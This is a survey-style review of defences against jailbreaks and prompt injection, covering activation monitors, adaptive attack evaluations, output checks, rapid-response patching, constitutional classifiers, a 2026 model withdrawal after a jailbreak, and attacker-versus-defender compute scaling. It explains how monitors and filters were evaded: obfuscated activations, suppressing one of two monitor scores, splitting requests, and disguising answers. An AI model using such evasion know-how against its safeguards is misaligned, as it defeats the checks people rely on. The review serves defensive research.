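A monitor can also check a model's activations for signs of an attack. Bailey and colleagues (2024), in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, evaded several such monitors by finding activations that looked harmless but still led to harmful answers. These activations appeared to be widespread, so a monitor can't just learn a short list of them.

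JBShield, a more recent monitor, calculates one score for harmful content and another for signs of a jailbreak, and flags a request only if both are high. Its designers tested an adaptive attack that lowered the first score and raised the second, and reported no successes. Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, noticed that an attacker only needs to lower one score. Their attack lowered the harmful-content score and succeeded up to 53.4% of the time.

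Derya and Sunar then built a replacement that has done better. It takes 15 measurements of the model's internal refusal signal, at several layers and positions in the text, and flags unusual combinations. An attacker therefore has to suppress the refusal signal while keeping the combination of measurements normal. Their best attack, designed with full knowledge of the defence, succeeded 7% of the time and required 13 times as much computation. However, they tested their own defence and considered only automatically found strings.

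### Why fixed tests mislead

Participants in the human contest in *The Attacker Moves Second* beat all 40 challenges between them. After each attempt, they could see the agent's reasoning and actions and revise their text. Both people and the search attack tried 29 of the scenarios. The search attack succeeded in 69% of these, and at least one person succeeded in every one. The best individual who attempted all 29 succeeded in 75%.

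The table compares earlier results with results from tailored or human attacks. The two tests in each row often used different requests or conditions, so the gaps are only approximate.

| Defence | Success in the earlier or fixed test | Success of a tailored or human attack | Later tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | As low as 1% | Over 95% | Nasr and colleagues |
| MetaSecAlign | 2% | 96% | Nasr and colleagues |
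| PIGuard, with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 71% | Nasr and colleagues |
| MELON, with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 89% | Nasr and colleagues |
| Circuit breaking | 3.8% on average | 100% | Nasr and colleagues |
| Cygnet | 0% | 70.4% | Li and colleagues |
| JBShield | 0% | 53.4% | Derya and Sunar |

Nasr and colleagues give two reasons why fixed test sets mislead. First, the sets are small and designers often build their defences around similar examples, so a defence may stop known attacks without resisting attacks in general. Second, nobody can list all the attacks that people might invent, so real attacks will differ from those in any test set. A near-zero score can even be a bad sign, because defences with such scores were often among the easiest to break.

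Other studies also find that tests with fixed attacks overstate how well defences work, though not always by the same amount. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, bypassed all eight defences they tried, with success rates above 50%. The gap between fixed and adaptive attacks was smaller in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026). On a small open-weight model, the strongest fixed attack succeeded 21.7% of the time and the strongest adaptive attack 41.8%, averaged across defences. On a second model, the difference was 11.5 percentage points.

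Some of the apparent benefit of adapting an attack may come from repeated tries. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li tested leading models from 2026 against attackers that could adjust after each reply. The attackers succeeded 0–1% of the time on their first turn and 8.3–19.0% of the time within 15 rounds. But with a 1% chance of success per try, 15 independent tries would produce at least one success about 14% of the time. To measure what adaptation adds, a test should also give a non-adaptive attacker 15 tries.

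### How much the failures prove

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large budgets because they wanted to know whether anyone could break each defence. Their results therefore don't show how much protection a defence offers against someone with little time or money. But successful searches were often short. On AgentDojo, the median number of queries before the first success ranged from 13 to 110 across combinations of model and defence.

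Nasr and colleagues also warn against ranking the defences by these numbers, because the tests used different tasks, models and attacks. Results depended heavily on the underlying model. The search attack succeeded in every scenario against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro, but in 75% of scenarios against GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model. Adding Spotlighting to GPT-5 Mini lowered the attack's success rate to 47%. The researchers believe that a larger attack budget would have overcome GPT-5 Mini too, but they did not test this.

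The study mostly tested defences one at a time, while companies usually combine several safeguards on a live system. In one informative exception, the search attack succeeded 96% of the time against MetaSecAlign alone and 64% of the time when PIGuard also screened the input. However, completion of ordinary tasks fell from 73% to 38%, a loss that few customers would accept.

All twelve defences are also post-hoc repairs. Their failure is good evidence that these repairs were weak and that their original tests were poor. It cannot show that safety built in during pretraining would have done better, because the study included no such model.

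### Stronger models and stronger attackers

Leading models have since become harder to attack. Dziemian and colleagues ran a public contest in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to inject instructions into 13 leading models. Every model was vulnerable, but success rates were low, ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

OpenAI has developed a form of adversarial training in which the attacker keeps learning. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacking model and several defending models together, so that each side faced a harder opponent as the other improved. The attacker edits something a defender will read, such as a web page, and can test different versions before submitting one. It earns a reward if the prompt injection works, while the defender earns one for resisting it and finishing the user's task.

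This process produced GPT-Red, whose attacks OpenAI then used in training GPT-5.6. Like the successful method for images, this approach keeps generating new attacks during training. It differs in that a learned attacker is not guaranteed to find anything close to the worst case.

When Wallace and colleagues set GPT-Red to attack GPT-5.6 in scenarios outside its training, fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded. None of the successful human attacks they had collected from 2025 still worked. On other attacks and tasks held out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted from just over 50% to 89% of the time. The 4% figure may understate GPT-5.6's vulnerability, because GPT-Red had also supplied the model's training examples. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red misses, and describe robustness as "far from solved".

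Results for Google's models show how a defence can look weaker against a stronger attacker. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks people wrote for the Gray Swan contest succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models. But replaying old attacks on a new model is a fixed test, even if people originally wrote those attacks adaptively.

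Kurakin and colleagues therefore built a new attacker from 16 AI agents that share notes and their best attempts. Against Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model they tested, it succeeded in 13% of 100 scenarios with up to 150 tries and in 34% with up to 320. It succeeded in 99% of scenarios against the older and smaller Gemini 3.6 Flash, so Google has made real progress, but determined attackers can still succeed. The researchers switched off Google's external protections, and the attacks asked for actions that were unrelated to the user's task but harmless. A model might be more cautious about an openly damaging instruction.

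### Rules outside the model

Another approach limits what the model can do if an injection succeeds. Progent uses ordinary program code to check each action an agent proposes, such as sending an email, against a list of permissions. CaMeL goes further by fixing the sequence of actions before the agent reads any untrusted text. Nasr and colleagues left defences of this second kind out of their tests because the attacks would certainly have failed in most of their scenarios. They also pointed out that these defences suit only some tasks. An agent cannot fix its plan in advance if the user asks it to follow the instructions in an email.

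In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) tested Progent with a small open-weight model. Progent reduced the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written specifically for Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a tailored attack that does worse than fixed ones is probably a poor attack. The tailored attack used a single handwritten template, and the researchers say that stronger, optimised attacks remain untested.

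*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a larger test, on models that held secrets. The attacker revised its strategy over hundreds of rounds and made more than 20,000 attacks on nine configurations of defences. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that didn't fail was a check in the application's own code, which examined each answer before the user saw it and allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks.

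Designers of these outside checks can state exactly what the system must prevent, which isn't possible for most language model defences. A program can check whether an email is going to an approved address or whether an answer contains a particular password. Jailbreaks are harder to handle this way because the harm often depends on what the answer means, and no simple rule can separate a dangerous explanation of chemistry from a student's lesson.

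## How fast can a developer repair a model that is already in use?

Most of the published defences that researchers have broken did not change during the attacks. But a company that runs a language model on its own computers can respond to attacks as they happen. It can watch for suspicious requests, close accounts, and add or retrain safeguard classifiers without changing the model they protect, so a jailbreak that works today may fail next week. This is the best argument for post-hoc repair, because no single safeguard has to be unbreakable as long as attacks are slow to find and quick to fix.

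The argument applies only to hosted models. Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, the developer can neither patch that copy nor see how people use it.

### Patching from a single example

Public attacks broke circuit breaking, the defence that altered a model's activations, within hours of its release. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers spot new jailbreaks quickly and block whole families of them, instead of looking for a defence against every jailbreak.

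To test the idea, they placed three language models behind Llama Guard 2, a Meta model that screens requests, and attacked them with six known techniques. One technique writes the request in a cipher, for example, and another steers a conversation towards a forbidden topic over many turns. The defender saw only a few successful jailbreaks of each type. The most effective defence worked as follows:

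1. Show an observed jailbreak to another language model, and have it summarise the technique and write imitations aimed at other harmful requests. Peng and colleagues made 1,000 attempts per technique and called this step "proliferation".
2. Mix the imitations with ordinary requests from real users.
3. Train the screening model to tell the two apart.
4. Adjust its threshold so that it blocks ordinary requests about as often as before.

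After the defender had seen one example of each technique, the success rate of new attacks using the same techniques fell by a factor of more than 240. For variants that the defender had not seen, such as a different cipher, it fell by a factor of more than 15. Attacks of both sorts succeeded about 1.3% of the time on average when the team trained the screening model on all the imitations, compared with 12% when it used only repeated copies of the observed jailbreaks.

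These results are preliminary by the standards of adaptive testing, because the researchers chose the variants in advance. They warn that attackers who know how the patching works may design attacks around it. The method also assumes that the developer can later recognise a successful jailbreak that its filter missed.

A patch comes too late if one harmful answer can cause a disaster. Patching helps more when misuse requires a long series of exchanges, because the developer has time to notice. Producing a chemical or biological weapon takes many difficult steps, which is why companies concentrate on universal jailbreaks in these fields.

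### Turning written rules into a classifier

A developer can also train a filter before anyone has attacked it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that Anthropic built around a "constitution", a list of rules about permitted and forbidden content. Under rules on chemical weapons, for instance, a model may explain high-school chemistry but may not help anyone purify restricted chemicals.

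A language model without refusal training first writes requests that cover every category in the rules, along with harmful and harmless answers. Software then creates more examples by translating and paraphrasing these, and by rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. Another model generates further attacks from descriptions of existing techniques. Anthropic adds harmless requests collected by contractors and uses the whole set to train two classifiers, one for the user's input and one for the model's output. To cover a new danger, the company can edit the rules and generate new examples without waiting for real attacks.

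The output classifier has to work while the answer is still appearing on the user's screen. After each token, which is a word or part of a word, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. Training minimises

λ · L(text) + Σₜ B(y, pₜ).

Here pₜ is the estimate after t tokens, and y is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. B is a penalty that grows as pₜ moves away from y. L(text) is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, which helps prevent overfitting, and λ sets its weight. During training, pₜ gradually changes from the latest estimate to the highest so far. This matches how the filter works in use, where a single estimate above the threshold ends the answer.

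### Thousands of hours of attacks

Sharma and colleagues tested prototype filters on Claude 3.5 Sonnet by offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to get the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (plausible range 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

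The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for a commercial product. The contest therefore showed that a filter could resist skilled attackers for a long time, but left open whether a usable filter could do the same.

The contest also gave a rough measure of what each layer contributes, with the classifiers stopping far more attacks than refusal training did. Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of the participants' prompts against different versions of the system. About 16% drew a harmful answer from a model with no refusal training, and about 14% from a model with it. Adding the input classifier cut the rate to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%. The starting rate was low probably because participants had reworded many questions until they asked for something less harmful.

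A revised version was much more practical. It raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in the 5,000 conversations sampled, and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. The classifiers cut the success rate of a large set of computer-generated jailbreaks about chemical weapons from 86% to 4.4%. Some of these attacks used techniques absent from the training data, but none came from an attacker who could adapt to the defence.

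Anthropic then let the public attack a version of the system for a week in February 2025. According to Anthropic's blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which shares the paper's title, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get the system to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody succeeded on all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, and Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak.

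The company deliberately made no repairs during that week, and an automatic grader told participants whether their answers were detailed enough. Criminals would have no such grader and would have to find out by trying the instructions. The demonstration therefore tested an unpatched filter against a motivated crowd with good feedback, and the filter lasted less than a week.

### A cheaper second generation

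Further tests exposed two weaknesses in the 2025 design. Attackers could split a harmful request into pieces that looked harmless separately, or have the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only to someone who had seen the request. The design was vulnerable to both because one classifier checked only the input and the other only the output, and neither checked the two together.

These tricks also make the model less useful. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) applied two such attacks to Claude Opus 4 on a test of graduate-level science. The model's score fell from 74.2% to 49% with one attack and 32.3% with the other. The researchers were worried by this gap because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce performance less.

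The developers replaced the input and output classifiers with a single "exchange" classifier that scores the answer together with the request. This roughly halved the rate at which red-teamers found serious vulnerabilities, but filtering took 50% more compute. To reduce the compute, they added a lighter classifier that screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a better classifier. The lighter classifier can raise many false alarms without annoying users, because its alarms lead to a second check instead of a refusal.

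For the first check, the final version uses a linear probe, which is a linear classifier that scores the protected model's internal activations while it writes an answer. The model has already computed the activations, so this costs almost nothing. For a mid-sized open-weight model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. If the probe's score is high enough, the separate classifier also scores the exchange, and the system decides on the basis of

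0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

Combining the two works well because they tend to make different mistakes. Their scores on a set of jailbreak attempts agreed less closely than the scores of two separate classifiers did. This partly reduces the concern that layered safeguards may all fail on the same inputs.

The table compares the systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested. A serious vulnerability is an attack that gets a system to answer more than five of eight weapons questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

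| System | Filtering cost (2025 design = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found | Share of real traffic blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers (2025 design) | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then a better one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

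The new design clearly requires less extra computing, which Anthropic puts at about 1% for the final system. The company also reports that refusals of harmless requests fell by 87%, but this compares the new rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% measured in 2025. The rebuilt 2025 design in the table blocked 0.073% of traffic, so the reduction due to the new design itself is closer to a third.

The gain in robustness is less certain. Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found no universal jailbreak. They found one serious vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. At the older system's rate of discovery, their 198,000 attempts would have uncovered 3.7 vulnerabilities on average. If discoveries were independent, red-teamers would still find at most one vulnerability about 12% of the time in a system no better than the old one.

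Contests of this kind can also miss the best attackers. Participants found no universal jailbreak for the system in the third row of the table, but experts working outside the contest found some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### Why most blocks can be mistakes

Harmful requests are rare, so most of the requests that even an accurate filter blocks are harmless. Suppose 100 out of a million requests are harmful. A filter that blocks 95 of them and 0.1% of the rest will block about 1,000 harmless requests, so only about 9% of its blocks will be correct.

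In general, if h is the share of requests that are harmful, c the share of these that the filter catches and f the share of harmless requests it wrongly flags, then the share of blocks that are correct is

hc / (hc + (1 − h)f).

For half of the blocks in the example to be correct, f would have to fall to about 0.0095%, or one wrongly blocked request in every 10,500 harmless ones. If only ten requests in a million were harmful, about 1% of the original filter's blocks would be correct.

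Anthropic's 2026 system blocked 0.05% of real traffic, or 500 requests in a million. If 100 of the million were harmful and the system caught 95 of them, 19% of its blocks would be correct. A second check helped keep the block rate low. The probe flagged about 5.5% of traffic, or 55,000 requests in a million, for this check, and the system then let more than 99% of these through.

A company cannot safely close an account because of one block when most blocks are mistakes. Repeated blocks are weaker evidence than they seem, because false alarms are more common on some subjects. If false alarms were random, someone who sent 100 harmless requests to the filter in the example would have only about a 0.015% chance of three or more. But Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers increased refusals more noticeably for questions about chemistry, and the probe in the newer system flagged harmless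 scientific requests more often than a separate classifier did. A toxicologist may trigger the filter every day while most customers never see it, so a product can have a low average refusal rate and still be unusable for some professions.

### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body with about 100 staff, also attacks leading models and tells their developers what it finds. AISI reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) that its experts needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one system and over seven hours in another released six months later. AISI has broken every system it has tested. The forbidden information its universal jailbreaks extract is almost as accurate as what a similar model without safeguards provides.

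Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the head of AISI's red team, gave figures showing how unevenly companies apply their defences:

| Comparison | Less protected | Better protected |
|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| One model, other harmful requests and biological misuse | About 10 minutes | About 5 hours |
| Recent models from different providers | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

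The second row shows why reports about jailbreaks often conflict. A company can truthfully say that a model withstood months of testing on biological weapons, while people on social media make the same model produce other forbidden material within minutes. Davies attributes the progress mainly to companies' investment in particular safeguards, and much less to the models becoming more capable. AISI found that basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems.

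The 40-fold rise comes from only two systems, and Davies calls time a rough measure. The tests also differed, because a jailbreak that was already public worked on the first system, whereas the second required a new one. Rapid response is best at blocking known attacks, so the comparison is good evidence that patching works but weaker evidence that the next new attack will be much harder to find.

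Attackers have improved as well. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In May, The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the red team got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. The seven-hour test covered a different danger, so the two times aren't directly comparable, but they don't suggest that the effort required keeps multiplying every six months.

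Whether seven hours is a long time depends on how quickly the developer responds. If an expert takes seven hours to find a universal jailbreak, uses it until the developer blocks it, and then starts again, the expert has a working jailbreak 98% of the time when each repair takes two weeks and 77% when each takes one day. With one-day repairs, the figure falls to 19% if each attack takes 100 hours, the time one red-teamer needed to find a universal jailbreak for Anthropic's exchange classifier. This calculation ignores account closures and assumes that successive jailbreaks are equally hard to find, but it shows that slowing attacks or speeding up repairs is of limited use without the other.

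### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, a dispute over one jailbreak took a commercial model offline for more than two weeks. The dates and technical details below come mainly from *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) by Anthropic, which had an interest in presenting the jailbreak as minor.

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of partners working on computer security. Both used the same underlying model, which it described as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards. Before the release, internal teams, the US government, AISI and private organisations spent thousands of hours attacking these safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

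Anthropic had set the filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a "safety margin". Filters are most likely to make mistakes near the boundary between what they allow and what they block, so with a wide margin, an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary reaches only low-risk tasks. Fable 5 had a wider margin than any earlier Anthropic model. At launch, Anthropic acknowledged that the safeguards were stricter than ideal and would frustrate some users.

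Researchers at Amazon then found a way round the filters. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on 12 June, three days after the release. The controls barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

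Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the report with the government and Amazon, and trained a new classifier aimed at the behaviour it described. The classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Officials allowed a group of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 became publicly available again on 1 July.

The new classifier also raised more false alarms during routine programming and debugging. Anthropic passed blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, and told users when it did so. A false alarm therefore usually led to a weaker answer rather than a refusal.

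The repair therefore took at most 18 days from the order to the end of the controls. That time included reviewing evidence and negotiating, so training the classifier alone may have been much quicker. The 99% figure applies to the technique in Amazon's report. Peng and colleagues' filter also stopped nearly all attacks of a type it had seen, but it protected less well against variants. Anthropic reported no comparable figure for variants of Amazon's method, but it did report that researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, AISI's counterpart, had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

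### How serious was the bypass?

On the evening of the order, Anthropic published its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. According to the statement, the order cited national security but gave no details of the danger, and officials had described the evidence only verbally. Anthropic understood that officials were concerned someone had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It replied that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. In later tests, every model Anthropic tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the demonstration code.

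If these tests are right, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing new, but officials still had reason for concern. The Amazon researchers had obtained one example of exploit development, which Anthropic later listed in its published filter categories as a high-risk activity that Fable 5 should block. Officials could not know in advance whether the same method would work on vulnerabilities that only Fable 5 could find.

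The two sides also disagreed about what should justify withdrawing a model. Anthropic argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough, no leading company could release a new model. AISI's findings support the factual part of this argument, since it has found universal jailbreaks, which are far more serious, in every system it has tested. The same findings could justify more caution with the most capable models, because their developers must expect someone to break the safeguards eventually.

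Anthropic is now drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others so that companies and governments can describe such cases in the same terms. The early version, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors add up scores for four properties:

- Capability gain measures how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available.
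- Breadth measures how many different targets or kinds of attack the technique works on.
- Ease of weaponisation measures how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability measures how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

The total sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise but not lower. They might raise it if, for instance, the jailbreak revealed a critical flaw in widely used software or no quick repair existed. A jailbreak with no capability gain is CJS-0, whatever its other properties. On Anthropic's account of the evidence, Amazon's bypass would probably be CJS-0.

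Capability gain depends on the date of the assessment. Anthropic's example is a jailbreak that makes a model find Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been severe then but counts as CJS-0 today, because every security scanner now detects the flaw. This approach makes sense when assessors want to know how much one jailbreak adds to existing risks. But a dangerous ability stops counting once several companies have released models with it, even if attackers cause more harm overall. A government concerned about total harm might want a fixed baseline instead.

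For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to begin deploying temporary protections as soon as it has confirmed the severity. The company now plans to monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, and it keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate attacks. Some customers dislike this data policy, a drawback of monitoring that refusal rates don't measure.

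### Making filters less strict

Blocking a newly discovered technique can be easier than restoring access for harmless work. Fable 5 could outperform experts on some complex biological tasks, and Anthropic's assessments showed that it could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. Anthropic therefore launched the model with filters that blocked almost all biology questions, so that it could offer the model's other abilities while it worked on a more precise filter.

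Anthropic deployed the more precise filter on 7 August, about two months after the first release. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how staff rewrote the classifier's constitution to list harmless uses in detail, asked internal and outside experts for comments, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model fell by about 85%. Patients could now get help with laboratory results and symptoms, and doctors could get help with more of their clinical work.

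Anthropic still diverted questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so the public version remained unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development. Growing a dangerous virus can be a step towards either a vaccine or a weapon, and the text of a request may not show which one the user wants. The company therefore checks who is asking through its Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives professionals access to several other Claude models with looser biology safeguards.

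## Do larger models and more computing power favour attackers or defenders?

The hours experts need to break a system indicate how hard it is to break, but they are difficult to compare with what its developer spends on defence. Computing power is easier to compare because developers use it to train models to resist attacks and attackers use it to search for inputs that still work. A defence keeps pace if the computing power attackers need grows at least as fast as the computing power defenders use.

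Let D be the computation a developer spends on defence, and A the computation an attacker needs for a fixed success rate, such as 2%. Over a limited range, a simple formula can approximate the relationship:

A = c · D^s

On a graph with logarithmic scales this is a straight line with slope s. If s is 1, doubling D doubles A, so the success rate stays the same when both sides double their spending. If s is below 1, doubling both favours the attacker, and if s is above 1, it favours the defender.

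In an invented example with a slope of 0.5, a developer spends $1 million on defence and an attacker needs $100 to reach a 2% success rate. Both then double their spending. The attacker now needs 2^0.5 times as much, or about $141, to reach 2%, but has $200 and so succeeds more often than that. After ten doublings, the developer is spending about $1 billion, while the attacker needs only $3,200 to reach 2%. With a slope of 1, the attacker would need about $102,000.

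### What size and training add

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) measured this relationship in two families of open-weight models, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion to 14 billion). In six tasks, the models chose between two labels, judging, for example, whether an email was spam, whether a film review was positive or which of two conversations was more harmless. A seventh task tested whether chat versions of Qwen2.5 refused harmful requests.

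All three attacks added a short string to the text. The simplest tried random strings until one worked. The second used gradients to choose better replacements for parts of the string, and the third built the string piece by piece from the most promising candidates. The researchers counted only examples the model had got right before the attack, so they didn't mistake ordinary errors for a lack of robustness.

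Increasing size alone did not reliably protect models from attack. On film reviews, the gradient attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, however, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no difference when the task was to say which of two words was longer.

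Adversarial training worked much more consistently. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked the current model, added 200 of the altered texts to a growing pool, and trained the model on a mixture of altered and ordinary texts. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds, and therefore fewer examples, to reach a given level of robustness, but they still needed more computation in total because each round uses more on a larger model.

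Larger models were also more robust when the attack changed slightly. After training against attack strings at the end of the text, larger models kept most of their robustness when the string appeared 90% of the way through, while smaller models improved more slowly or stopped improving. No model reliably resisted strings placed at the beginning.

For spam detection, the slope was below 1 at every model size, which means that if both sides double their computation, the attacker succeeds more often. Howe and colleagues don't give a more exact figure. The slope was even lower when the attack differed from the one used in training.

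Their extrapolation to future models is more encouraging for defenders. With the same amount of computing power spent on adversarial training, larger models take more computing power to attack. If this trend continues, attacking a large enough model could eventually take more computing power than defending it. Developers would then keep pace by building larger models and training them against attacks, since extra adversarial training on a model of fixed size would still fall behind. Their measure of the computing power used for defence excludes pretraining the larger model, though developers usually do this anyway to improve the model's abilities.

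How much compute each side starts with also matters. In *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, a talk on earlier results from the same project, Gleave (2024) reported that the compute needed for an attack rose in proportion to the compute used for defence. That slope of about 1 is better for defenders than the later estimate, but the defender was using orders of magnitude more compute than the attacker. Gleave called the balance "very offense dominated" and added that larger models are harder to exploit but also more valuable to exploit.

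The gap in absolute compute arises partly because the defender's figure covers all the adversarial training, which protects the model against every attacker, whereas the attacker's figure covers one input. An attacker who needs a new string for every email must spend that compute again each time. A universal jailbreak removes much of this disadvantage because attackers can share it.

These results apply most directly to safeguard classifiers, which also assign labels to text. They are weaker evidence about chat models because Howe and colleagues adversarially trained only classifiers, and their attacks only added strings, while someone attacking a chatbot can reword the whole request. In their one chat task, larger models resisted attacks better, but the researchers suspect this was because the chat models had already had safety training. A more efficient kind of adversarial training, such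 as training against changes to a model's activations, could also improve the slope.

### Are more capable models harder to attack?

Companies don't publish how much they spend on defence, so tests of commercial models usually compare robustness with general ability instead. AISI found almost no relationship between the two when it compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, with how often attacks from a public contest worked on them. Differences in GPQA scores accounted for about 10% of the variation in attack success (R² = 0.097).

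The attacks came from a month-long contest in spring 2025, which AISI ran with Gray Swan and described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). Almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break rules in 44 simulated jobs, such as handling medical records or shopping for a customer. Every model engaged in every forbidden behaviour at least once. The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and replayed them on 19 models, including some that were not in the contest.

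Some comparisons between individual models fit the weak correlation between ability and robustness. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini had similar abilities but differed greatly in how often attacks succeeded. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o and did better on tests of ability, without a matching gain in robustness. AISI adds that greater ability can even help an attacker, because a capable model may hold a conversation in a code or language that a weaker monitoring model cannot understand.

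An R² of 0.097 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3, which is imprecise because it comes from so few models. If AISI compared the same 19 models, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly −0.2 to 0.7, where positive values mean that more capable models are more robust. The comparison also mixes models from companies that invest very different amounts in safeguards. Buyers therefore can't infer security from capability, though capability might still improve security when safeguards are equal.

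Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, found a much stronger relationship when they also took the attacker's ability into account. They removed the refusal training from 22 open-weight models and had them attack 29 target models, making more than 600 pairs. The attackers used four techniques that imitate human jailbreakers, such as role-play and gradual escalation over several messages, and had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests. The researchers measured ability with MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test.

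Abler attackers succeeded more often, and success fell sharply once the target's ability exceeded the attacker's. For a typical target, their fitted curve is

logit(success rate) = 1.73 × [logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)] − 0.79,

where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). When attacker and target have the same score, the formula predicts success on 31% of requests. An attacker that scores 62% should succeed on about 9% of requests against a target that scores 80%. With the scores reversed, the figure is 68%.

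Four early Llama models from Meta were much more robust than their scores predicted. Llama 2 models were known to refuse too much, and the smallest Llama 3 model seems to have had adversarial training. These exceptions support AISI's view that robustness depends on the effort a developer puts into safeguards, although the later Llama models followed the general trend.

The steep curve is compatible with the weak correlation in AISI's data, because a model can easily withstand a much weaker attacker and still fail against a good one. The strongest attacker in the study by Panfilov and colleagues scored only about 62%, well below the leading commercial models, whereas the contest attacks came from skilled people who could learn from their failures.

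Panfilov and colleagues predict that human attackers will become less effective as models overtake them. They assume a human attacker would score 89.8% on MMLU-Pro, but that score is a doubtful measure of skill at jailbreaking. In their data, attack success correlated more strongly with an attacker's scores in subjects such as psychology and philosophy than with its scores in science and engineering. They also acknowledge that their four techniques don't cover everything a person might try.

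Attackers can also use AI models instead of relying on human ability. In late 2025, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. Someone who removes the refusals from a new open-weight model therefore has an attacking model only slightly less capable than the newest commercial systems, and possibly more capable than older ones still in use. Under the fitted curve, defenders gain little from advances that attackers can soon match.

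### More reasoning before answering

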